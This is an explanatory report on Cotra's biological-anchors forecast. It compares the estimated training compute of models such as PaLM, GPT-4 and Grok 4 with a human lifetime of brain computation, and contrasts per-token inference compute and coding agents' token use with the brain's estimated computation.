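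When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. For each test, it fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose training compute is known. It then reads off the compute that matches the unknown model's score and takes the median across tests. Epoch AI checked this method by leaving out known models one at a time and estimating their compute from the others. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models, which perform extra computation before they answer, because their scores may relate differently to training compute.

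### When training runs passed 10^24 FLOP

Epoch AI's database began with the report *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) and now covers more than 3,500 models. The table combines estimates from that database, Cotra's figure for AlphaStar, and calculations from published parameter and token counts.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the lifetime anchor | Basis of the estimate |
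|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | DeepMind | 2019 | 10^23 | 0.1 | Cotra's figure |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 3.2×10^23 | 0.3 | Published parameters and tokens |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 0.9×10^24 to 1.1×10^24 | About 1 | Published parameters and tokens |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5×10^24 | 2.5 | Published parameters and tokens |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 21 | Second-hand reports about hardware |
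| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8×10^25 | 38 | Published parameters and tokens |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 6.4×10^25 | 64 | Test scores |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6×10^26 | 460 | Hardware and company statements |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5×10^26 | 500 | Epoch AI's estimate |

Megatron-Turing NLG is a borderline case. It has 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens, for which the formula gives 8.6×10^23 FLOP, about 14% short of the anchor. But the formula leaves out repeated calculations. To save memory, programs that train large models often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. Counting a repeat of the whole forward pass would raise the multiplier from 6 to 8 and the total to 1.1×10^24, which is past the anchor.

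PaLM clearly passed the anchor. Google trained its 540 billion parameters on 780 billion tokens, which comes to 2.5×10^24 FLOP at the standard 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Training runs therefore first passed 10^24 FLOP in October 2021 or, at the latest, in April 2022, less than two years after Cotra's report.

GPT-4 passed ten times the anchor, or 10^25 FLOP, within a year of PaLM. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated had used at least that much training compute. Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data with estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP.

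According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later assessment of Cotra's report, describes a 2025 analysis in which John Crox compared her assumptions with Epoch AI's data. He found that she had underestimated the annual growth of effective compute, which combines spending on computing, the price of computing and improvements in algorithms.

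### GPT-5 and the models of 2026

Newer models do not always take more training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 was the first main GPT model to use less than its immediate predecessor. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from its main body of text, and had applied it to a smaller model. The exact amounts are uncertain, but GPT-5 would fall below the lifetime anchor only if it had used less than a sixtieth of GPT-4.5's estimated compute.

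Transformer reports two explanations for the pause from people who expect training runs to start growing again. Companies need time to build data centres large enough for the next increase, and researchers had meanwhile found more efficient ways to use computation to improve performance. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips, and probably more.

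The leading closed models of 2026 have no firm public figures for training compute. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, by then more than a year old, as the largest known training run. That is weak evidence that nobody has trained a larger model, because companies now have enough hardware to do so. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. If all of it were used for one training run at 40% of peak speed, it would perform 10^27 FLOP in about 19 days.

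### How much the anchor could change

If the anchor counted more or less of a person's life, training runs would still have passed it between 2020 and 2023. Cotra notes that counting from conception instead of birth would not materially change the estimate. Stopping at age 18 would lower the anchor to 5.7×10^23 FLOP, more than GPT-3's training took but less than Megatron-Turing NLG's. Counting only waking hours up to age 32 would reduce the original anchor by about a third, to 6.7×10^23. Counting a full life of 80 years would raise it to 2.5×10^24, about the same as PaLM's training and an eighth of the estimate for GPT-4's.

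The brain's speed is much less certain. Carlsmith's central figure is 10^15 FLOP/s, but he finds anything from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible, which implies a total of 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP over 32 years.

| Assumed speed of the brain (FLOP/s) | Computation in 32 years (FLOP) | Training runs had passed it by |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 2019 (AlphaStar) |
| 10^14 | 10^23 | 2020 (GPT-3) |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 2022 (PaLM) |
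| 10^16 | 10^25 | 2023 (GPT-4) |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 2025 (Grok 3) |
| 10^18 | 10^27 | No known run |

The dates are close together because training compute has grown quickly. If compute grows fivefold each year, a tenfold larger anchor is crossed only about 17 months later. For example, using Kurzweil's cautious functional estimate of 10^16 moves the crossing from PaLM to GPT-4.

The last row uses Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for an emulation at the level of spiking neurons. Running such an emulation for 32 years would take 10^27 FLOP, twice the compute used to train Grok 4. Training runs have therefore passed a human lifetime of computation only under the functional estimate.

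Errors in the estimates of training compute do not change the conclusion that training runs have passed 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI grades the estimates in its database as accurate within a factor of 3, 10 or about 30. Its guide lists GPT-4 as an example of the least certain grade, and an error of that size could put GPT-4's training below the anchor. But the estimates for PaLM and Llama 3.1 405B do not depend on leaks or test scores. Meta reports that it trained the Llama model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP, or 38 times the anchor.

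It is less certain that training runs have passed 10^26 FLOP, the top of Carlsmith's range. The estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4 are only 4.6 and 5 times that figure, so both models would still be above it if the estimates were three times too high, but not if they were ten times too high. Epoch AI labels its Grok 3 estimate "high-precision", which makes the larger error unlikely. Its next-highest estimate in the same list, 1.5×10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, is speculative. Epoch AI thinks the true figure is probably between 5×10^25 and 2×10^26, so that model could be above or below 10^26.

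Epoch AI also doesn't adjust its FLOP counts for precision, so multiplying two 16-bit numbers counts as much as multiplying two 32-bit numbers, although it takes less hardware. This matters more for comparing training runs from different periods than for comparing them with the brain, where the uncertainty is far larger.

Matching the brain could require even more than 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith puts the probability that it needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s below 10%. Running at that speed for 32 years would take 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times as much as training Grok 4 took.

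## Why passing the lifetime anchor did not by itself bring human-level capability

The lifetime anchor implied human-level systems by about 2022 only if machines learned as efficiently as children do. Cotra had thought this unlikely, so passing the anchor without human-level systems did not contradict her forecast. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why models trained with many lifetimes' worth of computation still lacked abilities that most adults have, and more than one may be right.

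### What models could do before and after the crossing

GPT-3, which was trained in 2020 with about a third of the anchor's computation, had seen far more text on almost any topic than a person ever reads. Cotra nevertheless judged it much less useful than a person in virtually all jobs that depend on language. It could pick up a pattern from a few examples in its input, but the tasks it succeeded at were mostly ones that a person could do in under a minute from the description alone. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy compared it to someone who thinks for no more than a second about each word. Code-completion programs that used smaller language models were already on sale, and Cotra thought them slightly useful for routine work.

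Nothing abrupt happened when training runs passed 10^24 FLOP. In May 2022, a month after Google announced PaLM, Epoch AI noted that nobody had yet developed transformative AI.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks progress since then by measuring time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives a horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, whose training took roughly 21 times as much computation as the lifetime anchor. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR evaluated in March 2026, reached at least 16 hours. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its current tasks can't give reliable measurements above 16 hours, so the true figure could be much higher.

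A model with a 16-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks that long, and much human work takes more than two working days. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's report, cautions that METR's horizons do not translate perfectly to real life. Alexander cites a guess by the AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, that AI systems would need horizons of a few weeks to a few months before they could start seriously improving themselves.

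### Children learn from much less data

People speak English at about 2.5 words per second in conversation. A child who heard speech at that speed for 16 hours a day, without a pause, would have heard about 950 million words by the age of 18, far more than real children hear. If a token is about three quarters of a word, GPT-3 was trained on more than 200 times that number of words, and Llama 3.1 405B on about 12,000 times that number.

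There is a similar gap in games. Cotra notes that people generally train for a few years to reach professional level at StarCraft or Dota 2, while AlphaStar and OpenAI's Dota program trained on many lifetimes of play.

GPT-3's training used close to a human lifetime's total computation, but the process did not much resemble how a person learns. The model was trained on the equivalent of about 100 times as much experience as a person has, with only about 3×10^12 FLOP for each second's worth of text. That is about 300 times less than the functional estimate for a second of brain activity.

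The learning method may explain part of the difference. Developers train neural networks with gradient descent, which makes the same kind of small adjustment to the parameters for every example, whereas a person can work out what a new fact implies and change many beliefs at once. In 2020, Cotra saw little sign that researchers would soon design by hand a method that learned as efficiently as people do. She thought it more likely that they would use gradient descent to produce a model with its own, better way of learning, which is called meta-learning.

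Counting words exaggerates the gap in one respect, because children also learn from what they see, touch and do, and from how people respond to them. Models also learn more specialist subjects and foreign languages than any one person masters. A fairer test would be to train a model on a child's whole experience, or on only as many words as a child hears. If such a model matched an adult's command of language, the extra data could not be essential. A shortage of data could not be what held models back if they stopped improving however much data they received.

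Meta-learning also suggests that a lifetime is the wrong period to compare with training. A newborn already has a brain that learns efficiently, but a network starts with random parameters, so training has to do some of what evolution did for people as well as what childhood does.

### What evolution may have supplied

The genome limits how much evolution could have passed on. Each base pair can take one of four values, which is two bits, so the human genome fits into about 750 megabytes. The brain has about 1.7×10^14 synapses, or roughly 28,000 for every bit in the genome, so evolution can't have specified the strength of each one. GPT-3's parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up about 350 gigabytes, more than 450 times as much as the genome.

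A short recipe can still be valuable. Cotra thinks evolution probably shaped the brain's overall architecture, its systems for attention and motivation, the rules by which synapses change, and the order in which a child's brain develops. All of these could make learning faster without storing much knowledge.

A short recipe can also be very hard to find. To estimate how much computation evolution used, Cotra assumed that the first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. She then assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any moment, each with a nervous system like a nematode worm's, which she put at 10^4 FLOP/s:

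10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

This is the evolution anchor, which is 10^17 times the lifetime anchor. It probably far overestimates what engineers would need, because natural selection searches slowly and wastefully. Cotra gave it a weight of 10%, and Karnofsky considers it very conservative.

Another of her hypotheses, the genome anchor, assumes that a transformative model needs only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, about 7.5×10^8, but has to learn from examples that each last a year or more. Its median is 3×10^33 FLOP. Cotra was sceptical of this one too, partly because of a cheaper case. Mice have about as much DNA as people. If the size of the genome determined the cost of training, then training a model smaller than a mouse brain to learn new video games as quickly as people do should take about 7.5×10^8 examples of an hour each:

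10^11 FLOP/s × 3,600 seconds × 7.5×10^8 examples = 2.7×10^23 FLOP

That would have cost only a few million dollars in 2020. Researchers had tried meta-learning without producing such a model, which she took as substantial evidence against the hypothesis. The failure is evidence against there being a cheap way to find whatever evolution found, but it doesn't show how much of the gap between models and people comes from inborn structure.

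### A brain that computes more than 10^15 FLOP/s

If the brain does more useful computation than Carlsmith's central figure, the lifetime anchor is too low, and training runs passed a human lifetime of computation after 2022 or have not passed it yet.

A higher estimate of the brain's computation would explain a delay, but not why models need so many more examples than people do. This explanation also assumes that the additional activity contributes to intelligence. The strongest argument against that assumption is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, is confident that engineers could in principle build a mind as capable as a person's with fewer operations per second than the brain usefully performs.

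One of his reasons is that neurons are slow. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain can do few steps in sequence and must do an enormous amount of work in parallel. A fast processor can do parallel work one step at a time, but a slow parallel system can't always speed up work that has to happen in sequence. Some tasks that take a brain a lot of computation should therefore take a computer much less. He also points out that neurons pump thousands of ions back across their membranes after each spike, and that the brain uses about half a million times more energy for its computation than the thermodynamic minimum. This is a reason to doubt that evolution had already brought the brain close to the best possible design, although heat loss is not the same as wasted computation.

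Yudkowsky allows for discoveries that could raise the functional estimate. He would not be astonished to learn that fast interactions with DNA inside neurons were computationally demanding and important to the brain's computation, although he does not think this example very probable. The estimate would rise if simpler calculations could not replace those interactions. But if models reached human-level ability across the board with much less computation than the higher estimate, that much computation could not be a requirement.

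### Long tasks and the neural-network anchors

Cotra put most of her weight on three hypotheses that require far more computation than a lifetime. These are the neural-network anchors. They use the brain to estimate how large a transformative model would be, and evidence from machine learning to estimate how much experience it would need:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the FLOP that the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second (three or four words, for text).
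- H is the effective horizon length: how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse.
- P is the number of parameters.
- K × P^α is the number of examples that a model of that size needs. Cotra estimated K at about 1,700 and α at about 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples.

Cotra expected a transformative model to run at about 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times the functional estimate for the brain. To estimate its number of parameters, she considered how often it would have to run its network. People speak a few words per second and react in 100 to 250 milliseconds, so 0.1 to 10 passes per second should be enough. At 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per pass, each parameter would require 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP/s. She chose about 30 FLOP/s per parameter, which gives about 3×10^14 parameters,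 within the range of estimates for the number of synapses in the brain.

If each example lasts one second, the formula gives:

- Examples: 1,700 × (3×10^14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5×10^14
- Training compute: 10^16 × 1 × 6.5×10^14 ≈ 6.5×10^30 FLOP

The result is 6.5 million times the lifetime anchor. A factor of 10 comes from the model's higher speed, and a factor of 650,000 comes from its longer experience. A person takes about 10^9 seconds to grow up, and this model would train for 6.5×10^14 seconds.

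Longer examples multiply the total further. A language model's guess at the next word can be checked immediately, but someone who tries a new approach to a research problem may wait months to learn whether it was a good idea. Nobody knew which kind of example a transformative model would need, so Cotra divided the possibilities into three ranges. The weights in the table come from Epoch AI's summary.

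| Hypothesis | Effective horizon length | Median training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the lifetime anchor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 10^7 | 15% |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3×10^34 | 3×10^10 | 30% |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 10^14 | 20% |

The medians summarise very wide distributions, so putting a middle value for each quantity into the formula can give a result that differs from the corresponding median by more than a factor of ten.

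Cotra's main argument for long horizons is that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and that evolution selected for this ability over generations lasting months or years. It might also take months or years of experience to tell which of two similar models learns better.

She also gave several reasons why horizons might be shorter. A model can imitate experts, or learn from people who judge each step as it happens, much as a parent praises a child for doing homework that will benefit the child years later. It can also learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to longer ones. For example, OpenAI's Dota program learned with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty, and it made up for mediocre long-term strategy with its skill in fast combat.

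A small change in how well skills learned on short tasks carry over to longer ones can greatly change the total training compute. In one of Cotra's models, a fraction of the training examples lasts one second, the same fraction of the remainder lasts ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that fraction is 80%, and 4.4 years, about 150,000 times longer, if it is 20%.

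Alexander rules out the shortest horizons because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and have moved on to tasks that take hours. He also doubts that horizons of years are necessary, since people can divide most projects into parts that take less than a year. He finds a horizon of hours to days most plausible. Using only that horizon would barely change Cotra's forecast, because the higher and lower anchors roughly cancel out.

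The first part of his argument conflates two quantities. METR's horizon is the length of task a finished model can complete, whereas Cotra's is the length of experience a model needs to learn from one example. A model might learn from short examples and then complete long tasks by combining what it learned. If so, the rise in METR's horizons would be evidence that training examples can be short, and the estimates in the table's medium and long rows would be too high. If models instead failed mainly at work with slow feedback, however much they practised short tasks, that would support the higher estimates.

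### Better methods and the 2026 retrospective

A fixed amount of computation produces a better model each year because researchers keep improving network designs and training methods. Less efficient methods could therefore explain why 10^24 FLOP did not produce a more capable model in 2022.

To estimate the gain from better methods, Cotra relied mainly on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained image-recognition networks published between 2012 and 2019 until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark network of 2012. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months. An older survey of progress in six other areas of computing suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra expected slower progress on a transformative model than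 on narrow tests that many researchers were trying to beat, so she assumed a halving time of two to three years.

Progress on the leading models turned out to be much faster. The table applies three estimates of that progress to the 5×10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4 in 2025, and shows how much computation the same result would have taken with 2020 methods.

| Estimate | Time to halve the computation needed | Gain per year | Gain over five years | Grok 4's training at 2020 efficiency (FLOP) |
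|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 2 to 3 years | About 1.3× | About 4× | 2×10^27 |
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 16 months | 1.7× | About 14× | 7×10^27 |
| Epoch AI's data, as John Crox used them | About 8 months | 3.0× | About 240× | 1.2×10^29 |

The highest estimate puts Grok 4 well above 10^28 FLOP, Cotra's final median for the lifetime hypothesis, but at only about 1/80 of the median for the short-horizon hypothesis. The lowest estimate puts it below both medians. The estimates differ so much partly because they cover different tasks. Alexander reports later research in which the apparent speed of progress varied by a factor of ten depending on the task. Researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for a test like AlexNet's, but there was still a lot of room to improve the most advanced models.

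This error explains most of what went wrong with Cotra's dates. Her median forecast for transformative AI was about 2050. Tom Davidson published an updated version of her model in 2023. According to Alexander, both expected effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more computation, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but Crox's comparison puts the actual growth at 10.7-fold. Over five years, the forecast rate multiplies effective compute by about 600, and the actual rate multiplies it by about 140,000. Their forecasts for the computation itself were fairly close. Without the 1.3-fold gain they expected from better methods, they forecast growth of about 2.8-fold a year. Computation actually grew 3.6-fold a year, which happens to match their forecast for effective compute.

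Davidson's model gave a median of 2043 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of thinking. With Epoch AI's numbers, the same model gives 2030. Correcting a few growth rates moved the forecast 13 years earlier, which shows how sensitive such forecasts are to their inputs. The earlier date is not independent evidence that the model is right.

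GPT-5 is an example of progress that did not come from a much larger training run. METR's January 2026 table gives it a time horizon of 214 minutes, about 60 times GPT-4's, although its training probably took no more than about three times as much computation. METR later corrected an error that had inflated recent horizons by up to a quarter, but the error accounts for little of the difference. Some of the gain came from letting the model do more computation before it answers, rather than from more efficient training.

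Yudkowsky objects to treating better methods as a simple multiplier on computing power. He argues that if computation and methods were interchangeable at the rate Cotra assumed, researchers using the methods of 2006 could have built a professional-level Go program with only 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, which DeepMind built a decade later. He finds this implausible because nobody in 2006 knew how to train networks with many layers. New methods can make possible a task that no realistic amount of computing power could achieve before. The converted figures in the table are therefore most useful over short periods in which methods change gradually.

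### Whether a brain's computation is evidence about a machine's

Yudkowsky's broader objection is that the comparison with the brain was never informative. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated from the retina that the brain performs about 10^13 operations per second. He predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by 2010 and that AI with human abilities would arrive at about the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but AI with human abilities did not appear around then.

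Yudkowsky thinks Moravec's successors have repeated the mistake with different biological quantities. A brain runs on about 20 watts, he says, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers obviously use energy in very different ways. He argues that they also use computation in very different ways, and that people take the comparison of computation more seriously only because they know less about it. The computation an AI system needs depends on how much its designers know, and the brain is a single example of how much evolution needed using quite different methods.

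In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky answers that Cotra's report does not depend on developers following the path it describes. She estimated when one expensive approach, training a very large model, would become affordable. By then somebody may have succeeded with that approach or a cheaper one, so the estimate works as a soft upper limit. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he says he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060, because developers could by then afford some of the largest training runs anyone has suggested might be necessary. He concedes that computation may not be the main obstacle. Developers also need a way for a model to practise the most important tasks a huge number of times, which may be very hard for something like original research.

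The upper limit holds only if the computation-heavy approach works at all, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would. In 2021 he suspected that a network of GPT-3's design, scaled up to brain size, would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Alexander finds that the relationship between computation and performance has mostly held so far, without the paradigm change Yudkowsky expected. He also credits Yudkowsky with arguing that AI would arrive well before 2050, either because existing methods worked sooner than Cotra thought or because someone found better ones.

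Karnofsky's defence applies mainly to the high anchors. If developers could afford 10^38 or 10^41 FLOP and still had nothing transformative, some assumption shared by most of the hypotheses would have to be wrong. The lifetime anchor is low because of a single favourable assumption, that machines learn as efficiently as children. Failure at 10^24 FLOP counts against that assumption for the methods of 2022, but is compatible with all the higher anchors.

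## What a language model computes per token, set against the brain

A trained language model does a predictable amount of computation for each token, so its computation is much easier to calculate than the brain's. Models with published designs generate text using far less computation per second than the functional estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. The size of the gap depends on whether the comparison is per second, per word of text or per completed task.

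### The cost of one token

A forward pass takes about 2N FLOP per token, where N is the number of parameters used, because each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition. *CWM* (2025), Meta's paper on a model for writing code, derives this count, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses it for newer models.

Attention adds to this cost. It is the part of the network that lets each token draw on the tokens before it, which are called its context. In every layer, the model compares a list of numbers for the new token with a list for each earlier token, then combines information from the earlier tokens according to how well they match. If each list has d entries, the comparison takes about 2d FLOP per earlier token and the combining takes another 2d. With L layers and n earlier tokens, the total is:

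FLOP per token ≈ 2N + 4 × L × d × n

Tokens near the start of a text have few earlier tokens to attend to, so the average attention computation per token over a text of n tokens is half that for the last token, or 2 × L × d × n. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) give this formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They left attention's extra computation out of their training estimates because it was small for their models, which worked with about a thousand tokens at a time.

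Some current models accept inputs of a million tokens. The table shows how much computation per token inputs that long could add for a hypothetical network with 60 layers, lists of 7,000 numbers and 52 billion parameters in use.

| Earlier tokens | FLOP for the parameters | FLOP for attention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0×10^11 | 1.7×10^9 | 1.1×10^11 |
| 10,000 | 1.0×10^11 | 1.7×10^10 | 1.2×10^11 |
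| 100,000 | 1.0×10^11 | 1.7×10^11 | 2.7×10^11 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0×10^11 | 1.7×10^12 | 1.8×10^12 |

For a short conversation, 2N is accurate enough. Beyond about 60,000 tokens, attention takes more computation in this network than the parameters do. Many recent designs reduce that computation, for example by having some layers look back only a short distance, so the last two rows are closer to an upper limit than to a typical value.

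### Total size and running cost

In a sparse model, N is only the number of active parameters. Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral released for download in October 2026, is a recent example. As news.at's *Mistral Large 4* explains, the model contains 128 specialised subnetworks, called experts, and uses only four of them at each step, plus one that is always on. Mistral (2026) lists 52 billion active parameters out of a total of 1.05 trillion. (At the preview three weeks earlier, Gerke, in *Large 4*, reported 49 billion. The difference changes the results below by about 6%.)

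Each token therefore takes about 2 × 5.2×10^10, or 1.04×10^11 FLOP, if the context is short. GPT-3 had a sixth as many parameters but used all of them for every token, so it needed more than three times as much computation. The unused experts still take up memory, because the next token may be routed to them.

The next table applies the same calculation to several models, all writing 50 tokens a second.

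| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | FLOP per token | FLOP/s at 50 tokens a second | How many times below 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 (2026) | 119 billion | 8 billion | 1.6×10^10 | 8×10^11 | 1,250 |
| Mistral Large 3 (2025) | 675 billion | 41 billion | 8.2×10^10 | 4.1×10^12 | 240 |
| Mistral Large 4 (2026) | 1.05 trillion | 52 billion | 1.04×10^11 | 5.2×10^12 | 190 |
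| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 175 billion | 3.5×10^11 | 1.8×10^13 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 8.1×10^11 | 4.1×10^13 | 25 |

Mistral Small 4 has 6 billion active parameters, according to Mistral, or 8 billion counting the layers that convert tokens to numbers and back. The table uses the higher figure, which slightly overstates the computation per token because converting a token into numbers is a lookup that takes almost no arithmetic.

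The sizes of the leading closed models are unpublished, but a deliberately high guess gives a useful upper limit on how much they compute. A model with a trillion active parameters, about 20 times as many as Mistral Large 4, would need 2×10^12 FLOP per token. At 50 tokens a second with a short context, it would run at 10^14 FLOP/s, a tenth of the functional estimate.

### A second of running

Mistral Large 4, generating 50 tokens a second, uses about 1/190 of the computation that the functional estimate gives for a brain. By that estimate, one token takes about as much computation as the brain does in a tenth of a millisecond. In that time, the brain's 86 billion neurons produce about 9 million spikes if they fire once a second on average.

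Fifty tokens a second is a comfortable speed for a chatbot, but the choice is arbitrary because operators can run the same model faster or slower on different hardware. At 10 tokens a second the gap would be about 960-fold, and at 9,600 it would disappear. A long context also narrows the gap. In the imaginary network above, a token that follows a million others takes 1.8×10^12 FLOP, so writing 50 of them a second would take about 9×10^13 FLOP/s, 11 times below the functional estimate.

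### A word of speech or writing

If we count all of the brain's computation towards speech, a person whose brain runs at 10^15 FLOP per second and who speaks 2.5 words a second uses 4×10^14 FLOP per word. A word is about one and a third tokens, so Mistral Large 4 needs about 1.4×10^11 FLOP to write one. The brain therefore uses almost 3,000 times as much computation per word. This gap is 15 times larger than before because a model writing 50 tokens a second produces words 15 times faster than a person speaks.

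Counting all of the brain's computation toward speech overstates what speech requires, because a person who is talking also sees the room, stays upright, reads the listener's face and forms memories of the conversation. The gap is even larger for careful writing. By the same method, someone who produces 500 finished words in an hour uses 7×10^15 FLOP per word, about 50,000 times the model's figure, but most of that hour goes to thinking and revising.

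Reasoning models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. The user may never see these steps, but each token in them takes a full pass through the network. Suppose Mistral Large 4 writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before a 100-word answer. The answer is only about 133 tokens, so the reasoning multiplies the computation per visible word by 16. The gap between the model's computation per word and the brain's per spoken word falls from almost 3,000-fold to about 180-fold.

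### An hour of work

Comparing finished tasks avoids having to decide which words to count. At the functional estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second, the brain uses 3.6×10^18 FLOP in an hour of work. That is enough for about 35 million tokens from Mistral Large 4 with a short context.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many tokens coding agents use on real programming tasks. Coding agents are language models that can search through a program's files, edit them and run tests. Eight models each made four attempts at each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in published software. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code. Averaged over models and attempts, the problem that used the most tokens took about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest.

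If every token took as much computation as in Mistral Large 4 with a short context, 7 million tokens would take 7.3×10^17 FLOP, which is what the functional estimate assigns to 12 minutes of brain activity. Professional developers had estimated how long each problem would take a person, in bands from under 15 minutes to over four hours. By this count, even the problems that took the most computation would have used broadly as much as the functional estimate assigns to a person doing short programming tasks.

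But most of those tokens were text the agent was rereading. *FlowPlan* (2026), a paper on reducing agents' token use, explains that every call to the model includes the whole conversation so far, so the count grows with both the number of calls and the length of the conversation. If each call adds about the same amount of text, the total grows with the square of the number of calls, which is slower than the exponential growth Bai and colleagues describe.

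One run that Bai and colleagues examined in detail took 31 rounds. If each round added 4,000 tokens to the conversation, the agent would finish with 124,000 tokens of text. The tokens counted over all 31 calls would add up to:

4,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + 31) = 4,000 × 496 ≈ 2 million

Providers usually save, or cache, the model's intermediate results for text it has already processed. *FlowPlan* notes that caching lowers the price of tokens but not the number processed. This matches how providers count usage, but caching also avoids most of the repeated computation. With perfect caching, the model runs only the 124,000 new tokens through its parameters. In the imaginary network above, this takes about 1.3×10^16 FLOP, and attention roughly doubles the total to 2.6×10^16 FLOP, or 26 seconds of brain time. Without caching, the run would take about 3.5×10^17 FLOP, or nearly six minutes of brain time.

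By the functional estimate, the brain therefore does as much computation in an hour as about 140 such runs with caching, or 10 without. Repeated attempts and parallel agents can bring the total for a task up to that level. If an agent succeeds half the time and a test can detect success, it needs two attempts on average. A company that ran 140 agents on a one-hour problem and kept the best result would use about as much computation as the estimate assigns to one person's brain in that hour.

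Several agents may also share a job, with one writing code and others reviewing it. *Tokenomics* (Salim, Latendresse and colleagues, 2026) found that in systems of this kind, on average, 53.9% of the tokens were input, 24.4% were visible output and 21.6% were reasoning. Counting only the visible output would therefore leave out all of the input and almost half of the tokens the models generated.

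There is no fixed rate for converting hours of human work into tokens. Bai and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the developers' time estimates and the number of tokens used (0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). About 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. Token use also varied when the same agent attempted the same problem four times. The highest count was typically about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases up to 30 times the lowest.

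Using more tokens often didn't help. When Bai and colleagues compared attempts at the same problem, accuracy rose slightly from the attempt with the fewest tokens to the next and then levelled off. In the attempts that used the most tokens, agents repeatedly opened and edited the same files. A token count measures how many tokens an agent used, which can be much more than the problem required. The 3.6×10^18 FLOP for an hour of a person's time has a similar weakness, because it includes everything the brain does in that hour.

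Only three of the 500 problems were estimated to take a person more than four hours, so the study also provides little evidence of how much computation agents use on work that would take days.

### What the gap could mean

Part of the gap could come from the models using methods that need less computation than the brain's, part from their doing less than a brain does, and part from the functional estimate being too high.

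Methods that need less computation than the functional estimate are plausible, because that estimate is not a minimum. Progress in language models also suggests this. Mistral Large 4 needs less than a third of GPT-3's computation per token, yet it can carry out long programming jobs that were far beyond GPT-3. Six years of better designs and training, together with a larger total size, reduced the computation per token while raising ability. If one family of methods could improve that much, it would be surprising if the brain's own methods used the least computation possible.

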